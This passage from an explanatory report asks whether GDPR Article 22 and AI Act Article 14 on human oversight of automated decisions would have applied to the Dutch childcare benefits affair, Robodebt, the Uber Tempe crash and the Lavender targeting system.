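Of the four cases, these laws could directly cover only the Dutch childcare benefits affair, and only part of it. The GDPR began to apply in May 2018, about 18 months before the risk classification model stopped running, although an older EU directive had contained a similar restriction.

Many of the officials' reviews of the model's selections would probably count as human decisions under the 2018 guidelines, because the officials had the authority to change the outcome, could see the application and often cleared the parent. But they did not know why the model had chosen a file, so they would fail the test in the 2024 advice. The regulator did not investigate past cases for that advice and has not ruled on these officials.

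The guidelines fit them better. Someone who checks an application against every legal requirement has made a decision, whatever prompted the check. The advice is more useful for spotting unfair selection, since an official who knows the selection rule can object to it. But neither test would have removed the parents' main problem, which was the all-or-nothing rule.

Other practices at Toeslagen look more vulnerable. Staff shared risk scores with other teams, and the regulator warns that sharing them automatically can have significant effects before anyone reviews the case. If a computer also applied the thresholds for labelling parents as acting with intent or gross negligence, and nobody genuinely checked the result, the refusal of a payment plan that followed could well count as a solely automated decision. A new Dutch model for assessing benefit claims would probably also have to meet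 Article 14 from December 2027.

Robodebt lies outside European law, and Australia is still working on its own rules for automated decisions. If the GDPR had applied, the online phase would clearly have counted as solely automated, because the system could raise a debt without an officer. The earlier manual phase might have counted too, since officers like Colleen Taylor lacked permission to act on evidence that a person owed nothing. But Article 22 would have allowed the scheme if a law had authorised it with adequate safeguards. Article 14 of the AI Act would probably not have applied, because income averaging is a fixed formula and the Act does not generally treat such formulas as AI.

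Article 22 would be of little use in a case like the Tempe crash, even in Europe. It protects people from decisions based on their personal data, and Uber's car failed to recognise an obstacle in the road. Article 14's requirements for a standby supervisor seem more relevant, but the AI Act leaves cars largely to separate vehicle-safety laws.

Neither law covers the targeting of people in Gaza. The GDPR does not apply to national security, and the AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. Even an EU country's army could therefore use a system like Lavender without having to meet either law's standard of human involvement, though the laws of war would still require it to distinguish fighters from civilians.
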